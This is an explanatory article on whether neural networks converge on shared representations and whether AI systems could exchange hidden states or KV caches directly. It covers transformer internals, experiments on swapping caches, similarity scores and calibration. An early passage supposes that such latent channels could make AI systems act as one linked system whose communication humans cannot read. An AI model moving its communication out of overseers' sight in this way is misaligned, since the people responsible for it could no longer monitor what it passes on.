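# Representational convergence across neural networks and the exchange of internal states between AI systems

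## What one network could send another, and what stands in the way

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called vectors, before it produces an output. The vector at a given stage is the network's representation of the input at that stage. Researchers who compare two networks from different training runs often find that both arrange the same inputs in similar ways, so pictures or sentences whose vectors lie close together in one network also have vectors that lie close together in the other. Some of these researchers think larger models are approaching a single shared representation, an idea called representational convergence. If they are even partly right, one AI system (the sender) might pass its vectors directly to another (the receiver) instead of writing text. This is called latent communication.

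What networks can send each other affects whether many AI systems would behave as separate minds or as one linked system. Models that exchange only text stay separate roughly as people do, because each works through its own material and passes on a summary that other models and humans can read. If they could easily use each other's internal states, they might act more like parts of one system, and much of their communication might be unreadable to humans.

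### One sentence through a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Take the unfinished sentence "The last ferry leaves at". A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. This token embedding is the earliest thing a sender could transmit, and it holds very little, because "at" has the same vector in every sentence. (The word "embedding" on its own usually means something larger, a single vector for a whole text or image.)

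The layers add the context. Each one has an attention part, in which a position draws on the positions before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately. Both add their results to the incoming vector. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, defines the hidden state as the vector that leaves a complete layer for a given token. Hidden states are one kind of activation, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably. In the upper layers, the hidden state for "at" can reflect the ferry, the departure and the likelihood that a time comes next.

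A model also stores some of the vectors it computes for attention in the KV cache. At each layer, it multiplies every token's vector by weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "at", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each token so far, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model keeps them in the cache. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) gives the cache's dimensions for Qwen3-8B, an open model: 36 layers, with eight keys and eight values per layer and 128 numbers in each, for a total of 73,728 numbers per token. A model that can use such a cache can continue the sentence without processing its words.

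The last step converts the final hidden state h into probabilities for the next token. A matrix gives each entry in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p = softmax(Wh + b). Suppose "nine" gets 0.5 and "ten" gets 0.3. A sender could transmit the whole distribution, and Liu describes a method, CIPHER, which comes close to this by sending an average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary generation samples a single token, so if it picks "nine", the message omits the 0.3 for "ten". Liu estimates that a token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits for common vocabulary sizes, but concedes that a longer message can describe the uncertainty in words, so the loss depends on how much text the sender may write.

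### Why the numbers do not carry over

Outputs have the same meaning in both networks. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two classifiers have the same classes, their outputs can be compared directly, class by class. Hidden units have no such shared meaning, because training rewards correct outputs but doesn't determine which unit does which job.

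Two networks can compute the same function but order their hidden units differently, so a hidden vector copied from one to the other can produce the wrong output. For example, a network with two hidden units might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Unit A computes x₁ − x₂, unit B computes x₁ + x₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is 2A + 5B. For the input (3, 1), the hidden vector is (2, 4) and the output is 24. A second network lists B before A and swaps the output weights to match. Its hidden vector is (4, 2) and its output is 5·4 + 2·2, which is also 24, and the two networks agree on every other input as well. But if the first network's output step receives the second network's hidden vector, it computes 2·4 + 5·2 = 18, even though every number was copied correctly.

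Reordering the hidden units of a two-layer network, along with their weights, leaves its output unchanged, however many units it has. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x), because σ acts on each unit separately, so σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x), and PᵀP is the identity. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives this proof. Ten hidden units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

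Without the ReLU, the network can be changed in even more ways without affecting its output. Rotating the hidden vector (2, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 2), and rotating the output weights (2, 5) the same way gives (−5, 2). The output is 20 + 4, still 24, whereas the original output weights would give 2. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general rule that any invertible matrix can be inserted between two linear layers, as long as the next layer contains its inverse. With the ReLU, the 90-degree rotation changes the output because −4 becomes zero. The hidden units of such a network can be reordered or individually rescaled by positive factors, but the hidden vector can't be rotated arbitrarily.

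A transformer's hidden states have no fixed axes, even though the network is full of nonlinear steps. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate all the hidden states at once without changing the model's output. One applies a rotation Q to the embedding table and to every matrix that writes into the hidden state, and applies the inverse of Q to every matrix that reads from it. The inverse cancels Q before each nonlinear step, and the next writing matrix restores it. The proof requires a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, because rotation doesn't change length. The alternative, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, but Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, so the result still holds. They then use such rotations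 as a first step in shrinking real models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Like the hidden state, the KV cache has no fixed coordinate system. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that the cached values can undergo any invertible change of coordinates without affecting the network's output, provided that the matrix after attention undoes it. In the basic attention formula, the same is true of the keys if the queries change to match.

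The random starting point largely determines which of these arrangements a network ends up with. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, observe that standard initialisation and the usual training algorithms treat hidden units alike. Shuffling the units before training therefore produces the same trained network with its units shuffled.

The symmetries do not rule out translation. If two networks differed only by a rotation, the opposite rotation would translate perfectly between them. But real networks may also differ in ways that the symmetries don't account for. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with similar outputs may reach them through quite dissimilar representations. Most of the dispute about convergence is over the empirical question of how much structure networks share once the arbitrary numbering is removed.

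Simpler differences between models also make transfer difficult. A vector of 4,096 numbers does not fit a model whose hidden states have 5,120. Models differ in depth, so layer 12 of one may have no counterpart in the other. One tokenizer may keep "ferry" whole while another splits it, so the positions after it no longer line up. Attention layouts also vary in the number of keys and values per layer and in how the keys encode position. Some recent hybrid models keep part of their memory outside the KV cache, in a recurrent state that *LatentPort* (2026) also had to transfer.

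These mismatches are at least easy to notice, because they usually cause a software error. When the shapes match, an exchange can fail without one. Khare took pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have identical dimensions and replaced each model's cache with the other's. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test where guessing yields about 25%, the 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 53% to 24% with the 1.7-billion model's cache, and the 1.7-billion model fell from 74% to 24% with the 0.6-billion model's. Yet the 4-billion model still scored 83% with the 8-billion model's cache, against 87% with its own, while the 8-billion model fell from 91% to 39% with the 4-billion model's. Shape can't explain these differences, since it matched in every pair. Some models might be related in ways their dimensions don't show, which could be part of the explanation, though this is a guess.

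### Copies, relatives and separately trained models

How far two models share a numbering depends on their history. Two running copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) share it completely. The same text at the same position produces the same internal state in both, so a receiver can use the sender's state without translation, though position still matters. In *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), one copy of Qwen3-8B read documents and wrote a note, and a second copy answered questions from the note's cache. When the second copy used the cache unchanged, it answered worse than with no documents at all, because the cache's keys encoded the wrong positions. Correcting the positions brought performance close to that of full recomputation.

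Models fine-tuned from a common checkpoint start with their hidden units numbered the same way, and the units seem to drift out of correspondence slowly. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 21 with the Llama 2 architecture, in effect checking whether each hidden unit in one model still matched the unit with the same number in the other. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

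Even when two models recognisably share a numbering, one may lose accuracy when it uses the other's cache. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) passed whole caches between eight pairs of models with a common base and found large losses, often more than half the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining documents. On average, about 11% of the layers were sensitive to the swap, and recomputing those recovered most of the loss. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, obtained much better results for some recent models. They gave updated models their predecessors' caches and asked them to look up single entries in long lists of records. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 lost 0.5% of the answers it got right with its own cache and GLM-5.3 lost 4%, but an updated Qwen3 model lost 78%.

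Averages can hide such losses. For the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, using the old cache at that length turned 13 of 49 correct answers wrong but 24 wrong answers right, so overall accuracy rose from 26% to 31%. Tao and colleagues describe a "partially shared coordinate system" and suspect that larger models with better retrieval tolerate the swap more easily. Four updates from three model families are limited evidence for this.

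Internal states are harder to exchange between separately trained models. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both saw the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. Such models never started from a common numbering of their internal dimensions. Shi and colleagues tested one pair with identical architecture but different pretraining runs. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the caches, and a general Qwen3-30B model answered from them. Every reuse method they tested lowered F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, and the largest drop was 0.32. For comparison, having the documents raised that receiver's score by only 0.30 to 0.36 in the main experiment. Between related models from the same family, most methods had lost less than 0.02 on average.

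*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) reports that three small models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, could use each other's caches once adapters had been trained between them. It also reports connecting a 16-layer model with a 4-layer one. The caches evidently had enough in common for adapters to learn to translate between them, at least in models of 100 to 400 million parameters.

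### Five tests, each harder than the last

The claim that two models share a representation can mean several things, and people often cite evidence for a weak version to support a strong one. It therefore helps to order the tests by strength.

1. The two networks have similar geometry. Researchers run the same inputs through both and compare which inputs lie near which, with a score that ignores rotation. A high score does not supply a way to turn one network's vector into the other's, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that representations which look similar can still lead to different outputs.

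2. A map predicts one space from the other. Researchers fit a function, here called a translator, on some inputs and check its predictions on inputs it has not seen. A small average error can still fall in just those directions that the receiver's later layers depend on. Tao and colleagues fitted a linear map between the caches of two DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash versions, and with 512,000 tokens of context the receiver found 40% of the entries through the map and 61% with the old cache left alone.

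3. A joined network works. The early layers of one model feed the late layers of another through a small map, a procedure called stitching, and the combination has to perform the task. This tests function instead of resemblance. But the imported state simply replaces the receiver's own processing of the same input, whereas a message in a conversation has to combine with a context that the receiver already has.

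4. The receiver uses the message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate what a message encodes from what the receiver does with it, and test the latter by substituting a well-formed message from a different example. The control can be sobering. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), a receiver answered 64.2% of a set of medical questions alone and 75.2% with a cache from the sender, but it reached 74.8% with a cache that belonged to another question. The sender in that experiment had no information that the receiver lacked, so there was little for the content to add. The accuracy gain by itself would have looked like communication all the same.

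5. The channel beats text. Even a message that the receiver uses may be no better than a sentence. Khare blended the caches of two Qwen3 models and compared the blend with a one-sentence written hint. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the 4-billion model did better with the blend (86.6% against 83.8%), and the 8-billion model did better with the hint (87.8% against 86.0%). The blend was about ten times faster to the first token of the answer in the former case. The comparison favours the cache somewhat, since Khare reports the best blending proportion for each test and the instructions for the hint forbade giving the answer.

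## Measuring how alike two networks' representations are

### From coordinates to distances

Hidden units have no common numbering, so comparing unit 7 of one network with unit 7 of another is pointless. Comparing the distances between each network's representations of the same inputs avoids this problem. If a network places "ferry" near "train" and far from "apple", rotating its hidden space or reordering its units does not change those distances. One can compare them directly with a second network's distances for the same three words, even if that network has a different number of units.

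The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning is its position in a network's space of activations, so that similar concepts are nearby points. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that points can only be near each other within one space. On their view, two minds would need the same dimensions to have similar concepts, and two networks with different units and connections don't share any. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions don't have to match. They ran the same m inputs through two networks, computed the distance between every pair of hidden vectors in each network (m(m − 1)/2 distances), and correlated the two lists of distances.

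Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some received light measurements as decimals, some received the same measurements in other codes, and some received only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour. Networks with the same kind of input but different numbers of hidden units, from three to ten, agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. In the decimal networks, hidden distances correlated at only 0.23 with input distances, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between networks trained on decimals and networks trained on list numbers was about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. In an earlier experiment, networks with three different codes for the measurements correlated above 0.8, which is less impressive because the codes themselves were strongly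 correlated.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similar neural states need not have similar content. Suppose, as in one of their arguments, that a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, wired to each other in the same way, were part of a larger brain, the same pattern might do something else or nothing, because its effect would depend on the other neurons they connect to. Whatever one's view of meaning, this is a problem for sending hidden states between networks, because two networks can have identical distances between their vectors while their later layers respond to those vectors differently.

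Neuroscientists faced a more practical form of the correspondence problem. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which unit of a computer model, or to which voxel in another person. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method, known as RSA, in three steps. Researchers estimate the activity pattern for each stimulus, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns (often one minus their correlation), and then correlate the table of dissimilarities with one from another system. They often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. The second table can come from another brain region, another species, a computer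 model or people's judgements of similarity.

As RSA came into wide use, more researchers were tempted to read too much into its results. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how mistaken inferences about mechanism could produce contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate vision.

### Four scores and what they ignore

Researchers now use many scores to compare artificial networks, and the scores differ mainly in what changes to a representation leave them unaffected. To compute any of these scores, researchers run n inputs through both networks and store the vectors in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They then subtract the mean from every column, so that shifting all of a network's vectors by the same amount doesn't change the score.

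**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** starts with a weighted sum of the units in each network, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. The next pair of sums, which must be uncorrelated with the first pair, gives ρ₂, and so on. A common score is the average:

CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r

The ρ's are the singular values of Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), where the Σ's are covariance matrices. CCA gives the same ρ's after any invertible linear transformation of either network's representation, including one that stretches some directions more than others.

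Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear changes to a representation, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument in favour, which is that the next linear layer could undo any such change. Opponents argue that these changes affect training, and that CCA becomes uninformative when there are more units than inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, some weighted sum of the units can usually reproduce any pattern across the inputs, so two unrelated networks can get a perfect score.

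SVCCA, or singular vector CCA, reduces the problem by first keeping only the directions in which each network's vectors vary most, then applying the same formula. Rotation and uniform scaling still don't affect the score, but stretching some directions more than others can, because it can change which directions are kept.

**Procrustes distance** is what remains after one rotates or reflects one network's points to fit the other's as closely as possible:

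d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The best Q can be computed exactly. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = VUᵀ. Procrustes distance is unchanged by rotations and reflections, but it depends on overall size unless one first scales both tables to the same size. It also requires both tables to have the same width. Q is useful in itself because it maps the second network's space to the first's.

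**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA can also be computed by making a table for each network of the dot products between its representations of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is unchanged by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but uneven stretching can change it. Statisticians introduced the same quantity in 1976 as the RV coefficient. Kernel versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, which can give more weight to inputs that lie close together.

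**Neighbour overlap** uses only the k nearest neighbours of each input i, written N_X(i) in one network and N_Y(i) in the other:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A k-nearest-neighbour overlap score ignores rotation, uniform scaling and any other distortion that leaves each input with the same k neighbours, so it does not measure how near those neighbours are.

These choices can change the result considerably. For example, suppose a network has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a second network is an exact copy except that one unit's values are ten times as large. CCA gives a perfect score of 1, while linear CKA gives 0.71 and the Procrustes distance is about 90% of the size of the second table. CCA is more useful if a translator can rescale each unit separately, but it misses an obstacle if the translator can only rotate.

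### Neighbour overlap by hand

In this example, two imaginary networks each have a single hidden unit, so each network represents six words as points on a line. Network B's numbers are generally larger than network A's, and it places "apple" closer to the vehicles than to the other fruit. Each word's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) are as follows.

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
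|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0 | 0 | train, bus | train, bus | 2 |
| train | 1 | 30 | ferry, bus | bus, apple | 1 |
| bus | 3 | 40 | train, ferry | train, apple | 1 |
| apple | 10 | 55 | pear, plum | bus, train | 0 |
| pear | 12 | 90 | plum, apple | plum, apple | 2 |
| plum | 13 | 120 | pear, apple | pear, apple | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.67. The misplaced "apple" lowers the overlap in other rows as well as its own, because it replaces "ferry" as a neighbour of "train" and "bus". In B, "apple" is still a neighbour of "pear", although "pear" is no longer a neighbour of "apple". The larger scale of B does not affect the overlap.

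The overlap of 0.67 compares with an expected 0.4 if the two networks were unrelated, since each of a word's two neighbours in A would then have a 2 in 5 chance of also being one of its two neighbours in B. For k neighbours among n inputs, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which falls to about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. An overlap of 0.15 would therefore be below chance with six inputs but strong evidence of similarity with 1,024.

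### Why bigger networks score higher

The chance level of CKA is much harder to keep low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it rises with the networks' width, the number of units in the layers being compared. Larger models are usually wider, so a higher CKA score between them may not mean that they are more alike.

To calculate the size of the effect for two networks that have nothing in common, let X and Y contain independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n inputs and d units.

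- The table XᵀY has d² entries. Each adds up products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero, but its square averages n − 1. The numerator of CKA is therefore about d²(n − 1).
- XᵀX has d entries on its diagonal, which are sums of squares and therefore large. The square of each averages (n − 1)(n + 1). The other d(d − 1) entries have squares that average n − 1. Together they come to d(n − 1)(n + d).
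- YᵀY gives the same total, so the denominator of CKA is also about d(n − 1)(n + d).

Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, this is 4,096/5,120, or 0.8. Networks with 512 units would score 0.33 on the same number of inputs, so measured similarity could more than double with network size even though none of the networks shared anything. Increasing the number of inputs to 100,000 would reduce the wide networks' score to 0.04. The units of real networks are correlated with one another, so these networks behave like narrower ones. This lowers the chance level but doesn't remove the problem. Among the 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues examined, the ratio of width to number of inputs was as high as 8.

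Having many units and few inputs can inflate measured similarity, because each input then has a large dot product with itself and comparatively small ones with the others. These large values fall on the diagonal of each network's table of dot products and dominate it, so the two tables look alike whatever else they contain. Gröger and colleagues prove, for Gaussian features, that measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows with a fixed number of inputs, whatever its true value below 1.

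RSA compares only pairs of different inputs, so it leaves out the diagonal. An "unbiased" version of CKA also sets the diagonals to zero. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA's chance score stayed near zero at every width, and SVCCA's hardly changed. However, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that recording only some of a network's units can distort both SVCCA and CKA.

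Depth causes a separate problem that can affect any score. Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Suppose an unrelated pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above some high threshold. If the pairs were independent, the smaller networks would have a 13% chance of producing at least one score above it, and the larger networks a 90% chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller. Without assuming independence, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best score exceeds the average by at most a multiple of √log M, where M is the number of pairs. This bound grows slowly, but deeper networks also tend to be wider, which raises the score expected by chance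 in each comparison.

### Null calibration

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to find out what score the same two networks would get if their inputs didn't correspond. One keeps all the vectors but shuffles the rows of one table, so that the vector for "ferry" in one network might be paired with the vector for "plum" in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit already described shuffling as a significance test for RSA. Gröger and colleagues use it to rescale any score that has a known maximum:

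1. Choose the exact number to report, including any search for the best pair of layers, and a significance level α, usually 0.05.
2. Compute that number with the inputs correctly paired. Call it s_obs.
3. Shuffle the rows of one network and compute the number again. If it involves several layers, apply the same shuffle to all of them and repeat the whole search.
4. Repeat step 3 K times, with K at least 200.
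5. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s_obs, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. For K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201.
6. Compute the calibrated score, where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1:

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Calibration turns a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 into 0.25, and a raw neighbour overlap of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.01 into 0.14. Before calibration, the CKA score was nearly six times as high as the overlap score. The calibrated scores still measure different things, so they shouldn't be ranked against each other.

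Calibration has to repeat the whole search over pairs of layers, which is easy to overlook. Gröger and colleagues made pairs of networks from pure noise, with 2 to 128 layers each. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still gave deeper networks higher scores, but calibrating the maximum itself did not. On real models, their procedure removed most of the growth of CKA with model size, but not that of neighbour overlap. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum can itself remove such a trend.

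The shuffling also has to account for any groups in the data. If the inputs are frames from a few dozen videos, frames from the same video resemble each other, and treating them as independent makes the threshold unreliable. The solution is to shuffle within groups or shuffle whole groups. Shuffling adds little computing time. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles added about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap.

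Calibration can't show why two networks agree. Two networks that do little more than pass on the brightness of a photograph would agree far above chance, because the photographs differ in brightness. Laakso and Cottrell checked for this in 1998 by comparing each network's hidden distances with the input distances, as well as with other networks' hidden distances.

### Choosing a measure

Klabunde and colleagues' general rule is that a measure should ignore exactly the differences that don't matter for its purpose. When the purpose is to exchange internal states, those are the differences the translator can undo.

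If hidden states are passed without a translator, the similarity measure should ignore almost no differences between the two networks' representations. For example, a receiver fine-tuned from the sender's checkpoint might take in hidden states unchanged. CKA would be a poor guide in this case, because it gives a perfect score to two networks whose representations differ only by a rotation, even though a rotation is enough to ruin the receiver's output. It is better to compare the raw vectors for each input, coordinate by coordinate. If the translator can rotate the hidden states, Procrustes distance is suitable and also supplies the rotation. If it can apply any linear map, CCA or SVCCA is closer to what is needed, provided there are many more inputs than units.

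Neighbour overlap suits retrieval, where a system only has to find the stored item closest to a query. It is also the safer choice for comparing models of different widths, although calibrated or unbiased CKA also works if the overall layout matters. The number of inputs needs to stay the same across comparisons. Shi and colleagues point out that with a fixed k, a larger set of inputs brings the neighbours closer and so tests finer distinctions. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs are the nearest 1%, while ten among 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%. Lower overlap in the larger test doesn't by itself show that the networks are less alike than the smaller one suggested.

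No measure has performed best overall in benchmarks. ReSi, which Klabunde and colleagues published in 2025, covers 14 architectures, each trained from ten random seeds on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. One of its tests checks whether pairs of networks with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy or output probabilities. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) compares new measures with 24 existing ones on ReSi and describes performance as very task-dependent.

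*Measuring the Measures* (2025) finds that stricter measures, which allow less freedom in aligning the two spaces, are better than looser ones at telling families of models apart. But the paper assumes that models from one family should look more alike than models from different families. If separate families are converging, a measure that correctly detected this would score lower. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) similarly judges measures by whether they separate different architectures and training methods, and it combines several measures on the grounds that similarity has more than one dimension.

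Using two measures that ignore different things is often more informative than looking for the best one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one score doesn't show convergence in every aspect of geometry. If neighbour overlap is well above chance but calibrated CKA is near zero, the networks probably place the same inputs close together but differ in overall layout. A single rotation is then unlikely to translate well between them, though a method that relies on nearby examples might. None of these scores tests whether one network can use the other's vectors, which is why some researchers prefer stitching.

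## Deciding whether larger models are converging

### The Platonic hypothesis

The claim that networks are converging is that better networks resemble each other more, a trend that can be seen only across many pairs because a similarity score describes just one. The claim also concerns where that trend leads. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave its best-known version, which is that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and training on enough of them recovers the reality that produced them.

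The claim that networks are converging on reality goes further than the claim that all good networks represent things alike. Networks could be alike because they learned the same patterns from the same internet text, without representing reality more accurately. Exchanging hidden states requires only that the networks represent things alike, whatever the reason.

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, each task a network has to do well rules out some representations, so fewer suit a thousand tasks than suit ten. Second, if there is a best representation, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may both be unable to and settle on different approximations. Third, they argue that training favours simple solutions and that this bias grows with network size. This would counter the ability of larger networks to fit the same data in more complicated ways,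 which by itself might make their representations differ more.

These arguments make convergence plausible but don't settle whether it happens. Even if few representations suit many tasks, those few might differ greatly. The argument from capacity assumes that there is a single best representation, ignoring rotations and the renumbering of neurons. The pressure from many tasks applies only to general-purpose networks, and Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common.

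### What an idealised learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for a simplified world. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event can appear as a photograph, a word or some other observation. A contrastive learner gets pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector f and bases its answer on the dot product of the two vectors. The best possible answer depends on how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict, so training pushes the dot products towards

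f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, and c is a constant. For example, suppose rain makes up 10% of all observations but 40% of those near a black umbrella. The ratio is 4, so the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

The PMI values determine all the distances between vectors. The squared distance between a and b is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), and c cancels out. If every event has exactly one photograph and one word, the words occur together exactly as often as the photographs do, so both have the same PMI values. A learner that sees only photographs and a learner that sees only words then end up with the same distances, so their spaces differ by no more than a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

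The derivation fails when observations don't correspond one to one. Suppose there are also beach umbrellas, which are as common as black ones, and rain makes up only 10% of the observations near them. Their PMI with rain is log 1, or 0. If people write "umbrella" for both kinds, rain makes up 25% of what occurs near that word, and its PMI with rain is log 2.5, or 0.92. The photograph learner then has two points, at 1.39 for black umbrellas and 0 for beach umbrellas, while the word learner has only one, at 0.92, so no rotation can make their representations match.

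Huh and colleagues suggest that two networks will align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. A description can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, for example, and it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". They leave open whether this limit matters in practice. In a preliminary test, language models aligned more closely with vision models when the captions were longer and more detailed.

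The derivation also assumes that both learners have the same kind of objective. Shi and colleagues analysed two common contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral loss, in a similar idealised world. With enough data, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the spectral loss, where t is the temperature setting. This function always increases, so distances have the same order in both learners, and every input has the same neighbours. But it compresses long distances more than short ones, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners get. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs of learners had the same order of distances among eight inputs after about 17 billion examples. In image networks trained on 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. Real networks may therefore be far from the idealised result.

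Language models have yet another objective, predicting the next token. In one encouraging example from Huh and colleagues, language models arrange colours much as human perception does, and counting which colours occur together in images gives roughly the same arrangement. But colour is a favourable case, because colour words match the visible property unusually well.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective. They grouped the models by performance on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then used photographs of places to measure neighbour overlap within each group. The more capable the group, the more alike its models were, while weak models differed from each other in many ways.

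"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" draws its more surprising evidence from comparing vision models with language models. It gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured neighbour overlap with k = 10. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. Those closer to the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

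The highest overlap was only about 0.16, meaning that on average the networks agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks clearly share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences. The rise to 0.16 is weak evidence of where the trend will end, since it could continue towards 1 or level off at 0.2.

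### Local or global?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of data, with 204 pairs of language and vision models, and applied their null calibration to every score. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks seemed to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

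Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. On their view, networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships but not on a common overall geometry. Two networks can have identical neighbours but quite different distances, although identical distances guarantee identical neighbours. The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for local convergence, because the correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

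Results in astronomy provide some independent support. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models on telescope images and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Models that were better at predicting physical properties such as a galaxy's mass agreed more about which galaxies were neighbours, but their CKA scores were not higher. This held even between images and spectra, which have almost no low-level features in common.

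*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the shared neighbourhoods are really local. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour only because nothing is closer. In a large collection, a vision model and a language model can find different but equally sensible neighbours, such as a car in the same pose and a caption about the same make of car.

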